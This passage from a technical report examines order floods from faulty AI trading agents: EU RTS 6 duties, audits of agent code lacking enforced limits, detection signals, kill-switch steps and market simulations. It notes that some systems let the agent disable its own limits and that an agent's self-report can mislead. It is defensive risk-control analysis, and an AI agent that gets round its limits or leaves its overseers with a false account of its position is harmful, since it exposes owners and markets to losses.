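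The protection may be weaker if an order takes an indirect route. A retail broker might send its customers' orders to a second broker that is a member of the exchange. The second broker might treat the first as a single customer, with a credit threshold far too high to block one faulty agent's orders. Some retail orders never reach an exchange because a market maker fills them from its own inventory, and the rule's definition of market access doesn't clearly cover those. An agent's owner should ask the broker which limits apply to the individual account.

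RTS 6 applies to investment firms that use algorithmic trading. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, clarified the term in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). Trading is algorithmic if a computer algorithm determines any part of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a person has to approve the order before it goes out. Software that only suggests an investment to a trader does not count, as long as no algorithm carries out the trade. ESMA's examples of algorithmic trading include splitting a large order into smaller ones, as the code in the running case does.

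According to the briefing, if one participant's algorithm starts an order and another firm executes it, the executing firm is responsible for complying with RTS 6. If only one of the two is an investment firm, that firm is responsible. This would make the broker responsible for orders from a retail customer's agent, but ESMA's examples involve firms, so its position on retail customers is less certain. The rule is clearer for clients with direct electronic access, who send orders to a venue through a firm's trading membership. The firm that provides the access must ensure that its clients comply, and it bears sole responsibility if the client is not an investment firm.

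#### What regulators have said about AI agents

In 2024, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls because of the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. They found that most firms had such controls, but that practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA then issued a non-binding briefing. According to Deloitte's *Mind the gaps*, ESMA expects checks to be cumulative, so that a firm cannot avoid a limit by splitting an order. ESMA also considers hard blocks mandatory and strongly recommends additional warnings that a trader can override, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

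Neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II, the main EU law behind it, explicitly mentions AI. But Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* notes that ESMA expects firms' annual self-assessments to consider how AI influences their trading algorithms. A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains fully responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. A broker that built its trading agent on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic could not pass that responsibility on to the model's developer.

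The briefing also requires firms to retest an algorithm after a material change, such as retraining a machine-learning component or changing a risk threshold. Small adjustments can add up to a material change. For example, if an owner raises an agent's order limit by 10% a week, the limit will more than double in eight weeks, although no single increase looks important.

US regulators have mostly relied on existing rules. Nandi and colleagues cite a 2024 notice in which FINRA, which oversees US brokers, explained that existing duties also apply when a firm uses generative AI. Wang and Saxena report that in June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about AI trading agents at registered brokers, including their "herding behavior" and "correlated trading decisions". Both involve many agents acting together, a risk that limits on individual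 accounts do little to control.

### What audits of agent systems found

Wang and Saxena examined the published code of seven academic trading agents and found that none had code outside the model to enforce a stop-loss, a position cap or a loss limit. A stop-loss closes a position once it has lost a set amount. In the popular TradingAgents design, the stop-loss was only a field for the model to fill in on its report. FinAgent's code included a strategy with a stop-loss, but the program never called it. The QuantAgent paper describes a stop-loss and a separate agent to manage risk, but the released code contained neither.

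None of the seven releases can send an order to a broker, so none could cause a flood as published. They produce trading decisions or test strategies on past data, which makes the missing limits less surprising. These designs become dangerous when someone connects one to a brokerage account and assumes that the code includes the controls described in its paper.

Their study of 26 options-trading systems is more relevant to live trading because 22 of the systems can place orders. Ten of those 22 enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model. Seven others have a limit that the agent can clear or disable.

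| Group | Systems that can place orders | Enforce a limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Brokers' own connections for agents | 8 | 3 |
| Open-source projects with at least 20 stars on GitHub | 7 | 1 |
| Less popular open-source projects, chosen to show a range of designs | 7 | 6 |

The overall figure of ten in 22 makes these limits look more common than they are among widely used systems. Wang and Saxena chose the last group by hand, so it can't be used to estimate how common limits are. The first two groups include every system of each kind that they found, and only four of those 15 systems enforce a limit outside the model.

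Some systems include limits that don't block orders. The code for retail broker Webull's agent connection includes checks on an order's value and quantity, but neither of the two functions that check options orders uses them. In a project called tasty-agent, the only confirmation requirement is an instruction to the model, and the order tool sends a real order after a single request. By contrast, alpaca-options-agent runs a fixed risk check on each proposed trade before the model receives it, and the model can only decline trades that have passed. It was one of the two best-protected systems in the study, but it traded in a practice account and had no stars on GitHub.

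The counts are based on public code and documents, so a broker with an undocumented limit would count as having none, and a system whose user had switched off a documented limit would still count as having one. Wang and Saxena also used a language model to help score 13 of the 26 systems.

A system could get a full score in the audit and still not stop the running case, because a cap on the size of each order is enough for a full score but never blocks orders for 100 shares. The audit also did not test whether a position limit used the broker's records or the agent's. It would be useful for the next audit to test this, and to test whether a system would stop the running case.

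### What limits cost

A limit can also block orders that an agent should send. Nandi and colleagues measured this effect by running the same simulated markets with and without TradeGauntlet's limits.

The combined limits included four rules. The first rejected any order larger than twice the quantity that other traders typically offered at the best prices. The second stopped an agent from trading with itself. The third stopped it from keeping orders waiting at three or more prices on the same side of the market. The fourth capped the total quantity of its waiting orders on each side.

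When Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as a market maker, these limits reduced its matched trading (the smaller of the quantity it bought and the quantity it sold) by 3.2 lots per session, or about 15%. Of the 89 orders the limits rejected, 63 broke the rule about waiting at several prices, 16 would have traded with Sonnet's own orders, and only nine broke the cap on the total. Most of the reduction therefore came from a rule that has little to do with order floods. An owner worried mainly about floods could relax that rule and measure the reduction again.

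The limits hindered trading more for some models and tasks than for others. Claude Haiku 5.5 did about as much matched trading with the limits as without them, but when its task was to buy 40 lots, the total cap reduced the share it completed by five percentage points. Nandi and colleagues also tested conventional trading programs. For one program, the original total cap had almost no effect on the share of its order that it completed, but halving the cap reduced that share by about 20 percentage points.

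These figures do not show the downside of stopping the flood in the running case. TradeGauntlet's total cap would not stop it, because the cap counts only waiting orders and each market order leaves the count when it fills. A position limit would stop the flood, but Nandi and colleagues kept one on in every session, so they have no sessions without a limit for comparison.

Wang and Saxena's simulation suggests that a loose position limit can protect the market about as well as a tight one without reducing trading. Agents started with 300 shares, so a 300-share limit kept them from buying more. Gemini's agents tend to buy when prices fall, and in a calm hour with this limit and an automatic halt in place, their trading fell from 9.8% of their holdings to 4.1%. Raising the limit to 600 shares restored it to 9.8%. When the loss limit was also on, the higher position limit changed the average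 deepest fall in price by at most 0.1 percentage points.

A generous limit would also work in the running case. If the owner expected the agent to sell 1,000 shares but limited total sales to 10,000, the flood would stop after 20 seconds. The account would be 9,000 shares short and the price would have fallen by about 3%. That is a serious error, but without a limit the account would be short 299,000 shares. An owner can therefore leave plenty of room for unusual but legitimate trading, as long as the limit applies to total sales and uses the broker's count.

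## Detecting a flood from orders, positions and logs

A detector is a rule or model that reads orders, positions or logs and raises an alert. It doesn't block orders, so its value depends on how early it raises the alert and how quickly a person or program acts on it. The faulty code in the running case sends five orders a second, so every minute of delay adds 300 orders.

### Seven signals

A detector can count messages as soon as the agent sends them. Signals based on positions are available only after orders fill, and those based on losses or prices only after the market reacts. The table lists seven signals, roughly from earliest to latest.

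| Signal | Formula or rule | Data needed | Harmless activity that also triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message rate | New orders, changes and cancellations in the last minute | Order log | A market maker updating its quotes |
| Repeated orders | Orders in the last minute with the same stock, side, quantity and type | Order log | A program splitting a large sale into equal parts |
| Rejections | Rejected orders ÷ orders sent | Broker's replies | A market maker whose quotes run into a strict limit |
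| Record gap | Difference between the agent's recorded position and the broker's | Both records | A fill whose confirmation is still on its way |
| Position against the task | Shares sold ÷ shares the owner asked to sell | The task and the broker's record | A larger task that nobody entered in the detector |
| Speed of loss | Fall in account value over a minute ÷ value at the start | Cash, positions and prices | Bad news about a stock the account properly holds |
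| Price movement | Fall in the stock's price over a minute ÷ price at the start | Market prices | The same bad news, with no fault in any agent |

The first two signals have a weakness in the running case, because the flood begins exactly like the job the owner wanted, with ten identical orders in two seconds, and then continues at the same rate. A detector that compared each second's orders with the agent's normal rate during a sale would never raise an alert. It has to count orders over a longer period, such as a minute, in which the real job would produce only ten.

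The next table applies some invented settings to the running case, with the same simulated prices as before.

| Alert rule | First alert | Orders already sent |
|---|---|---|
| Record gap above 500 shares, checked every second | 2 seconds | 10 |
| More shares sold than the task requires | Just over 2 seconds | 11 |
| More than 15 identical orders in a minute | About 3 seconds | 16 |
| More than 20 messages in a minute | About 4 seconds | 21 |
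| Price down 1% in a minute | About 6 seconds | 30 |
| Account value up or down 5% in a minute | About 14 seconds | 70 |
| Account value down 5% in a minute | Never during the flood | 3,000 |
| More than ten rejections in a minute | Never, if no limit rejects an order | 3,000 |

The record gap gives the earliest alert even though its data arrive later than the order count. The agent's record is wrong from the first fill, so the gap appears before the agent oversells. The gap also points to the cause, whereas a high message rate could come from a bug or a busy strategy.

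A detector that checks only for losses misses the flood because of the temporary gain that also keeps a daily loss limit from triggering. Checking for large gains as well as large losses requires nothing extra and raises an alert after about 14 seconds.

Rejections depend on what limits are in place. If the broker refuses any sale beyond the original 1,000 shares, it rejects every order after the tenth. At five orders a second, an alert set at more than ten rejections would come after about four seconds. The limit has already protected the market by then, but the owner learns from the alert that the code is still sending sell orders.

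### How often to compare the two records

Reconciliation means comparing the agent's own figure for its position with the broker's record. Suppose a program does this every 60 seconds and a fault sends five orders a second. If the fault starts just after a check, up to 300 orders go out before the next check. If it starts at a random moment, the average is 150.

| Check or response | Orders sent by then | Shares sold short | Simulated price |
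|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation every 5 seconds | Up to 25 | 1,500 | $99.06 |
| Reconciliation every 60 seconds | Up to 300 | 29,000 | $94.64 |
| A person acts after five minutes | 1,500 | 149,000 | $93.75 |

Cutting the response time from five minutes to one helps the account's owner much more than it helps other traders. The account ends up owing 29,000 shares instead of 149,000, but most of the price fall has already happened by then. Protecting other traders in this market would require a response within seconds, so in practice a program would have to act on the alert.

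Frequent checks cause false alarms because, even in a healthy account, the two records often differ briefly while confirmations are on their way. One remedy is to ignore any gap that unconfirmed orders could explain, but this allowance should expire, for example after two seconds for each order. Without a time limit, the check would miss the entire flood in the running case, because the agent's code never confirms anything and all 3,000 orders would count as unconfirmed.

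### Missed floods and false alarms

Suppose a firm runs 40 agents on 250 trading days a year, or 10,000 agent-days, and floods occur on ten of those agent-days. The firm raises an alert when an agent sends more than a set number of orders in a minute, with at most one alert per agent per day. The detection and false-alarm rates below are invented, and the last column is calculated for this example.

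| Alert above | Floods caught | Normal days with a false alarm | False alarms a year | Share of alerts that are real | First alert in the running case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 orders a minute | 10 of 10 | 10% | 999 | 1% | 4 seconds |
| 60 orders a minute | 9 of 10 | 2% | 200 | 4% | 12 seconds |
| 200 orders a minute | 7 of 10 | 0.2% | 20 | 26% | 40 seconds |
| 1,000 orders a minute | 4 of 10 | 0.01% | 1 | 80% | Never |

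Because floods are rare, even a detector that is wrong on only 2% of normal days produces mostly false alarms. At the lowest threshold, staff would receive about four false alarms a day and might soon stop reading the alerts, as Knight's staff did with the emails that mentioned the fault.

The right threshold depends on how much false alarms and missed floods cost. If checking a false alarm costs $200, lowering the threshold from 60 orders to 20 adds about $160,000 a year in checking costs and catches one more flood. That is worthwhile if the flood would cost $1.8 million, as the running case does in the simulated market, but not if most floods would cost a few thousand dollars or if the extra alarms make people slow to respond to every alarm.

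Setting a separate threshold for each agent can produce fewer false alarms and fewer missed floods than using a single threshold for all of them. A market maker may send 1,000 messages in an ordinary minute, while 20 would be unusual for an agent that sells one holding. Separate thresholds work only if someone keeps the record of each agent's normal rate up to date.

### TradeGauntlet's rules and its learned detector

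Nandi and colleagues measured this trade-off in TradeGauntlet, their simulated market, though they were looking mainly for signs of manipulation. Three of their four fixed rules concern orders that an account places and then withdraws. An order counts towards these rules if the account traded on the opposite side of the market while the order was waiting, then cancelled it within 180 seconds with less than 10% of it filled. The detector raises an alert in any of these situations:

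- One such order is close to the best price and at least three times the quantity that other traders typically offer there.
- Such orders were waiting at three or more different prices.
- Two or more such orders were close to the best price and together reached three times that typical quantity.
- The account traded with itself, whether or not it cancelled anything.

The running case triggers none of these, because the agent only sells and never cancels.

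Fixed rules can also flag an honest trader because of a small difference in timing. Nandi and colleagues ran a legitimate market maker that replaced its quotes at regular intervals. When it replaced them every 170 seconds, the rules flagged 39 of 40 sessions. At 190 seconds, they flagged none because the orders were too old to count.

Nandi and colleagues also used a program to search for order patterns that benefited from the simulated price response without triggering the fixed rules, and found some. They then tried two other detectors on 2,400 new sessions of those patterns. The first used an order-to-trade ratio, the number of orders and cancellations divided by the number of fills. The second was a logistic regression, a statistical model that converts a weighted sum z of measurements into a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). Its seven measurements included the share of orders cancelled and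 the largest quantity on display.

| Detector | Searched sessions caught | Large market maker's sessions flagged | Other legitimate sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0 of 2,400 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| Order-to-trade ratio | 1,816 of 2,400 | 22 of 100 | 1 of 400 |
| Learned detector | 2,400 of 2,400 | 15 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| Any of the three | 2,400 of 2,400 | 23 of 100 | 1 of 400 |

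The learned detector wrongly flagged 15 of 500 legitimate sessions, or 3%. This average understates the burden on one trader, which received all 15 false alarms and would have to explain its trading in about one session in seven. Combining the detectors produced more false alarms and caught no additional floods.

The detector's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it appears. Nandi and colleagues trained the detector on 600 random examples from the same family of patterns that the search program later explored, so the test did not show whether it would detect patterns outside that family.

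Neither detector was built for order floods, and the order-to-trade ratio would be misleading in the running example. The agent sends 3,000 orders, cancels none and gets 3,000 fills, so its ratio is 1. An honest market maker that often replaces its quotes would have a much higher ratio. A team could train a flood detector on simulated sessions with planted faults, such as lost confirmations and repeated requests, then test it on a fault left out of training, such as a restart.

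The choice of legitimate traders matters just as much in such a test. Nandi and colleagues point out that an agent that only buys can never trigger a rule that requires trades on both sides, so a low false-alarm rate for that agent is weak evidence that the rule works. A test of a message-rate alert should include busy market makers, since an agent that trades once an hour would stay below almost any threshold.

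### Why zero alerts do not show that an agent is safe

A limit can make an alert impossible if it is set below the detector's threshold. One TradeGauntlet limit caps an account's waiting orders on each side at twice the quantity that others typically offer at the best prices, but the matching detector raises an alert only at three times that quantity. If the typical quantity is 10 lots, the account is capped at 20 and the alert requires 30. An accepted order can only shrink, through fills or cancellation, so the total can't reach 30 later.

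Nandi and colleagues prove that if the cap is m times the typical quantity and the alert threshold is k times, the detector never raises that alert when m is less than k, whatever the agent tries to do. They also ran a scripted pattern on 40 simulated paths. The alert appeared in all 40 without the cap and in none with it.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed the same effect with trades against its own orders. It triggered no alerts in sessions with limits on, but only because the limits rejected all 16 of its attempts. Anyone who read only the alert count would wrongly conclude that the model had stopped making the mistake.

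In the running case, a cap of 1,000 on total sales would also prevent a detector that looks for sales beyond 1,000 from raising an alert. A working agent sends ten orders and a faulty one sends 3,000, of which the broker rejects 2,990, and neither triggers an alert. The market is safe in both cases, but the faulty agent would flood it as soon as someone raised or removed the cap. A useful test report therefore gives the number of attempted orders next to the number of alerts. The tester should also switch the cap off on the simulated desk and plant the fault, to confirm that the detector can raise an alert at all.

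### Who caught the faults in AllPath

Published fault records for working AI trading agents are rare. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes one from a personal agent that began trading in August 2026 at live prices with simulated money. During market hours, conventional code checks the agent's trading rules and sends orders. Each night, a Claude model reviews the day and can propose changes to those rules.

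Zhang lists 20 faults and design problems. A reviewer who tried to attack the software found 13 of them before release, including one that could have caused the same order to be executed twice. A design decision resolved another, and the other six appeared while the agent was running.

| Fault in operation | What caught it |
|---|---|
| Four strategies remained drafts, so nothing was watching their stop-loss rules | The operator |
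| The software recorded orders as submitted although they never existed | The operator |
| A pasted email password contained an invisible character | The operator |
| A missing program led to repeated failed attempts to close an options position | Code, which contained the problem |
| A price feed supplied an unusable number | Code |
| The model produced an unreadable analysis | The agent's own check, after which code sent the matter to a person |

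AllPath recorded orders that did not exist, the reverse of the running case. The broker returned a message that looked like a success but contained no order ID, so AllPath logged the orders as submitted and used up five one-time trading rules on trades that never happened. No automatic check caught the error, and the operator found it by reading the journal. A comparison with the broker's list of orders would have exposed it, and would also expose the missing sales in the running case.

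The failed attempts to close the options position continued for two and a half hours, long after the agent had sold the related shares. The log contains only 18 attempts, about one every eight minutes. Code that retried every second would have made about 9,000, so a slow schedule may have done as much as any check to prevent a flood of messages.

The model's one clear success was catching a limit on position size written in the wrong units. One strategy gave the limit as a percentage, 12, while the rest of the file used decimals such as 0.2, so the limit could never take effect. During the nightly review, the model noticed the mismatch and proposed a correction, which the operator approved. The model could detect the error without any outside record because both numbers were in the file.

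People were good at finding faults that the software had no rule for, but they were slow. When the operator had to approve the model's proposed changes, the median decision took 8.8 hours and the fastest took 11 minutes. Even the fastest decision would have come a minute after the running case ended. These decisions were about strategy, though, and the operator might respond faster to an urgent alert.

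The automatic checks rejected none of the 56 changes that the model later made without approval. A safety mechanism for large losses was never triggered, and Zhang treats it as untested. The study covers one agent over seven and a half weeks, and the agent's operator is also an author, so the fault counts can't be used to estimate how often each layer would catch a flood.

### Why the agent's own report is weak evidence

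Suppose the owner in the running case asks the agent for a progress report after five minutes. The agent would probably answer that the sale has begun and 1,000 shares remain. That answer matches the agent's position record but doesn't confirm it, because the answer comes from the record. The broker's figures, however, show that the account has sold 150,000 shares.

An agent's report can be honest and clear but still wrong, so the owner should check it against evidence the agent did not produce.

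Warnings in a model's text are more informative than reassurances. One nightly report from AllPath's model included a remark that the position values looked the same as at the start of the session and might be out of date. A model in the running case could produce the same remark about a position that stays at 1,000. A detector could search the agent's text for such remarks and raise an alert, but their absence would not show that the agent was working properly. AllPath's review also takes place after the market closes, which would be hours too late for a ten-minute flood.

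Timestamps can also mislead. AllPath once displayed an order's submission time, 16:27 on a Monday, as its fill time. The order filled at 09:34 on Tuesday, and the operator misunderstood the position for 17 hours. A flood detector needs separate times for when an order was sent, filled and recorded, because the delay between them may be the first sign of a lost confirmation.

### What firms, exchanges and regulators can see

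No single party holds all the data for the seven signals.

| Party | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's owner | The task, the model's text, the agent's records and the broker's reports | Other customers' orders |
| Broker | Its customers' orders, fills, positions and cash | The task, the agent's own record of its position, and orders at other brokers |
| Exchange | Orders and trades on its own market | The owner's instructions and trading on other markets |
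| Regulator | Records from several firms and markets, often after the event | The model's text, unless someone has kept it and hands it over |

The record gap is the earliest signal in the running case, and normally only the owner can calculate it. A broker could approximate it by asking each agent to declare its task, such as selling 1,000 shares, and comparing the agent's sales with the declared amount.

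If 300 agents spread across ten brokers each sell 1,000 shares in response to the same headline, each broker sees about 30 ordinary sales. The exchange sees heavy selling and a falling price but no faulty account. Neither the brokers nor the exchange can tell from the orders alone that one headline prompted all the sales.

#### The duty to monitor in real time

The European Commission's RTS 6 requires an investment firm to monitor algorithmic trading under its trading code, including its clients' trading, in real time for signs of disorder. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function that does not report to that trader must do this monitoring. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. If the event in the running case is the eleventh order, the alert is due by about the seventh second, when the agent has sent about 35 orders.

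RTS 6 sets a deadline for raising an alert but none for responding to it. Staff must act "in a timely manner" and begin remedial action as soon as possible. A firm could therefore raise its alert on time and still let through 1,500 orders while staff decided how to respond.

Under the reconciliation rule, a firm must compare its own logs with the records of its brokers and trading venues, and must do so in real time if they supply the information in real time. Many brokers already send fills as they happen, so a check every 60 seconds is not enough for firms that use them.

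RTS 6 allows more time for alerts about possible market manipulation, which can arrive at the start of the next trading day, or at the end of that day if the process includes manual work. The firm must review this surveillance system at least once a year, including how well it limits false and missed alerts. Exchanges have a real-time monitoring duty similar to that of firms, and an EU regulation for trading venues, published in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, requires their real-time alerts within five seconds.

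These duties do not guarantee that anyone investigates an alert. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten UK firms that trade with their own money. Some had a backlog of alerts, according to Finance Magnates' *UK Watchdog Puts Algo Trading Firms’ Risk Controls Under the Microscope*. Some had no formal procedure for investigating alerts about market abuse, according to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*. Those alerts concern manipulation, but a flood alert in the same queue could also be investigated late or not at all.

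#### Whether a regulator can recognise an AI agent's orders

Under RTS 6, a firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind every order it sends to a trading venue. A firm that gives clients direct access to a market must also assign each client a unique code. After a flood, a regulator should therefore be able to trace an order through the firm to a particular program or client.

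That does not show whether an AI model made the decision, because RTS 6 does not require a label distinguishing AI models from conventional programs. ESMA warns in its 2026 briefing that when several algorithms run at once, supervisors may struggle even to establish which strategy was responsible for disorder, partly because firms define "strategy" differently. One firm may count its trading in many stocks as a single strategy, while another claims to have thousands.

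RTS 6 has no label for AI orders, but separate rules on order records, in the EU or elsewhere, might require more detail, so some regulators may be able to identify these orders. Some brokers can identify some of the agents that trade through them. Robinhood was able to count its customers' agent accounts because it offers agents a dedicated connection, and a regulator could ask for a list of those accounts. The list would not include an agent that trades through an ordinary account with the owner's login details.

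## Stopping the agent without making the fall worse

In the running case, every second between a reliable alert and a working stop adds five orders and 500 shares. A kill switch stops new orders and cancels waiting ones without input from the model. It ends the flood but leaves the account owing shares, and buying them back in a rush can move the price as much as the flood did.

### What to do, and in what order

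The first step is to block new orders at the broker or at another point that the agent's code cannot change. If the owner cancels waiting orders first, the faulty code can replace them faster than a person can cancel them.

The second step is to cancel any orders that haven't filled. The agent in the running case has almost nothing to cancel because its market orders fill at once, but an agent that quotes prices in 200 stocks could have hundreds of orders in the market. Some will fill before the cancellation arrives, so the owner needs the broker's final status for each one.

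After cancelling the agent's orders, the owner should revoke its credentials, the keys or tokens that its programs use to log in. This also shuts out any forgotten second copy of the program. Revoking the credentials first could disable a cancellation tool that uses the same key, unless the tool has a separate emergency login.

The owner can then find the true position from the broker's records. If the stop came after one minute, those records would show 30,000 shares sold and 29,000 owed. The agent's own record would still show 1,000 shares to sell, and anyone who acted on it would make the error worse.

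The last step is to decide who closes the position and how fast. A named person should make this decision for the firm in advance, because the agent is working from false figures and the staff on duty may be under pressure to act quickly.

#### How fast to buy back the shares

After the full ten minutes, the account owes 299,000 shares. Suppose the price in Wang and Saxena's simulated market returns to $100 before anyone starts buying. Under that market's price rule, steady buying then raises the price by the number of shares bought per second divided by 80.

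| Time taken to buy | Shares a second | Price settles at | Cost above $100 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 498 | $106.23 | About $1.8 million |
| 1 hour | 83 | $101.04 | About $310,000 |
| 6.5 hours, a full US trading day | 13 | $100.16 | About $48,000 |

Buying everything back in ten minutes would roughly double the owner's loss and push the price up about as far as the flood pushed it down. But waiting is risky because each dollar the price rises for other reasons costs the owner up to $299,000. Taking a day instead of an hour saves about $260,000, but a steady rise of about $2 over that day would cancel the saving. A firm can also pay someone else to take the whole position at once, as Knight did when it sold its unwanted shares to Goldman Sachs at a discount.

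### Why the stop must not wait for the model

A model that takes four minutes to decide is far too slow to stop the agent in the running case. Yet none of the 15 academic papers that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a halt that works without a reply from a model. In TradingAgents, the risk team can overrule the trader, but only after its models have exchanged messages. In QuantAgent's design, unusual volatility can trigger an alert, but the response has to wait for several models.

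A fast model could still make the wrong decision. It would receive the same false position data as the order code, and might treat the alert as a false alarm. If the fault began with a planted news story, that story would still be in the model's input.

Faster decisions can deepen a crash. In the larger price shock with 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell 17.3% when they decided every 240 seconds, 24.6% at 120 seconds and 35.9% at 60 seconds, because the faster agents sold into the fall sooner. With a rule-based freeze and loss limits in place, the 60-second agents added nothing to the 9.2% fall that the conventional program caused alone.

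#### What a restart can repeat

A restarted program may repeat the sale from its old position, as in the single-agent tests. It may also send orders that were waiting in a queue when the owner stopped it. If the agent has a long-term memory, its notes may still describe the sale as barely begun even after someone corrects the position.

The owner should therefore clear the queue, load the position from the broker and fix the fault before restoring access. A low limit on total sales for the first few orders would limit the damage from a faulty repair. Wang and Saxena also recommend saving a copy of the model's state and memory after the freeze, then replaying the day with clean data to find which inputs were wrong. They suggest restarting the agent with less borrowing and stricter confirmation requirements, and keeping doubtful memories separate until someone has checked them.

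### Three controls tested on 400 agents

Wang and Saxena tested a freeze, a set of limits and a news check, none of which needed a model's approval. The freeze stopped agents from sending orders for ten minutes whenever the price fell by three standard deviations within 60 seconds, or three times the typical size of a 60-second price change in a calm market. The limits, described earlier, capped each position and halted an agent after a 3% loss. The news check let an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirmed it.

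The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | Fake headline | Program sells 120,000 shares | Program sells 220,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Limits that halt the agent | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
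| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze worked well after the headline because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes. The first few sales lowered the price enough to trigger the freeze before most of the other agents could sell. The freeze could not reduce the 9.2% fall any further because it applied only to the agents, and the conventional program kept selling.

The limits acted too late to prevent every headline crash. The second source stopped the agents from responding to the false headline but made no difference to the price shocks, because there the agents were reacting to a real fall.

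A second source can also be wrong, since one news site may copy a hoax from another. When the check failed for half of 400 agents, the headline still crashed the market in 88% of runs. Adding the freeze and limits prevented all of those crashes. Checking only a source's name would probably have missed the four real hoaxes that Wang and Saxena replayed, which spread through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service.

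The freeze and limits still worked when Wang and Saxena varied the number of value traders, the price impact, the agents' speed and other features of the market. Across 15 settings, the fall stayed within 1.1 percentage points of its level without agents. But all of these markets had value traders who kept buying, so the price could recover once the agents stopped. A freeze would help less if the buyers had also left.

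#### The cost in false halts

In a calm hour with no shock, the freeze halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. At ten minutes each, Gemini's halts could take up an average of 24 minutes per calm hour. Luna's agents did not trade in calm hours, so the freeze had no trading to interrupt.

Raising the trigger to five standard deviations cut these figures to 0.2 for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. Combined with the limits, a freeze at this higher trigger still kept each fall within 1.5 points of its level without agents. The higher trigger is therefore a good choice for an owner who loses money whenever the agent is idle.

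The false halts happen because ordinary trades in a thin market can look like the start of a crash. By a rough calculation from the simulation's price rule, three standard deviations are about 20 cents. A sale of 300 shares by one agent lowers the price by 12 cents, so two such sales close together can trigger the freeze. The legitimate sale of 1,000 shares in the running case would also trigger it, because it lowers the price by 39 cents.

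A ten-minute freeze is also a poor way to stop a software bug, because the faulty code would start selling again as soon as the freeze lifted and could sell up to 1,000 more shares before the next freeze began. For a bug, the block should stay in place until a person removes it.

### How a stop-loss turned a small fall into a collapse

Wang and Saxena also tested a stop-loss with the same 3% threshold as their loss limit, but each agent sold its shares at that point instead of halting. The price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks.

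An invented example shows how this can happen. In it, 400 agents hold 300 shares each. Ten of them paid $101 a share, 100 paid $100 and 290 paid $99, so their stop-losses trigger at $97.97, $97.00 and $96.03. An outside event lowers the price to $97.90, which triggers only the first ten.

| Agents that sell | Shares they sell | Shares value traders buy | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 that paid $101 | 3,000 | 168 | $96.77 |
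| 100 that paid $100 | 30,000 | 258 | $84.87 |
| 290 that paid $99 | 87,000 | 1,210 | $50.55 |

The first ten agents sell far more than the value traders buy in the same second, so the price drops below $97. That triggers the next 100 agents, whose sales trigger the rest. The price falls by almost half in three seconds. This example keeps price impact at the level of a calm market, but in the simulation price impact rose with volatility, which would make the collapse deeper.

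The agents sell 120,000 shares in total, the same number as the smaller conventional program. That program causes a 2.6% fall, which is too small to trigger a 3% stop-loss. This may be why 50 of the 450 shocks did not end in a collapse. Luna's agents do not sell when prices fall, so the smaller program alone may never have triggered their stop-losses.

The freeze did not help, because the stop-losses ran separately on the broker's prices and bypassed it. With the freeze on, the larger program's sale still led to a collapse in all 150 runs. Wang and Saxena concluded that when many agents trade the same stock, a loss limit should halt the agent and leave its position alone. One investor with a stop-loss in a busy stock does not face the same danger, because selling a few hundred shares would hardly move the price.

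### Trading pauses imposed by exchanges

Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) is a US rule that pauses trading in a single stock. It sets a band around a reference price based on the average price over the previous five minutes. For large stocks, the band normally extends 5% above and below the reference price. Trades cannot take place outside the band, and if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

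When Wang and Saxena added a version of this rule to their market, the fake headline triggered no pauses in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still fell 8.2%. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price, and the band moved down with it. The real hoaxes also triggered no pauses in 1,500 runs.

That result depends on how the simulation updates the band. The simulated band follows the average continuously, but the actual rule changes the reference price only when the average has moved by at least 1%. In the running case, the simulated rule would not pause trading, for the same reason that a price collar with a moving reference never blocks an order. Under the actual rule, the reference price would stay at $100 for about the first 75 seconds. The price would reach the $95 edge of the band after about 50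 seconds, and if it stayed there, trading would pause about 15 seconds later. So the actual rule might have paused trading in some of the 300 headline runs.

The price band also differs, which would make a pause less likely. Wang and Saxena compare their market to that of a thinly traded stock but give it the 5% band used for large stocks. Many smaller US stocks have a 10% band, which an 8.2% fall would not reach.

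In the larger price shock, the simulated rule paused trading about twice per run. 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%, but without the pauses it reached 17.3%. Their orders queued during each pause and went ahead afterwards. US exchanges normally reopen a paused stock with an auction, which collects buy and sell orders and sets one price for them. An auction might attract new buyers for some of the waiting sales, so the simulation could understate the benefit of a pause.

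Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading in all US stocks. Trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies late in the day. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day. These halts would not help in the running case, because a 6% fall in one stock barely moves an index of about 500 companies.

### Cancelling trades after the event

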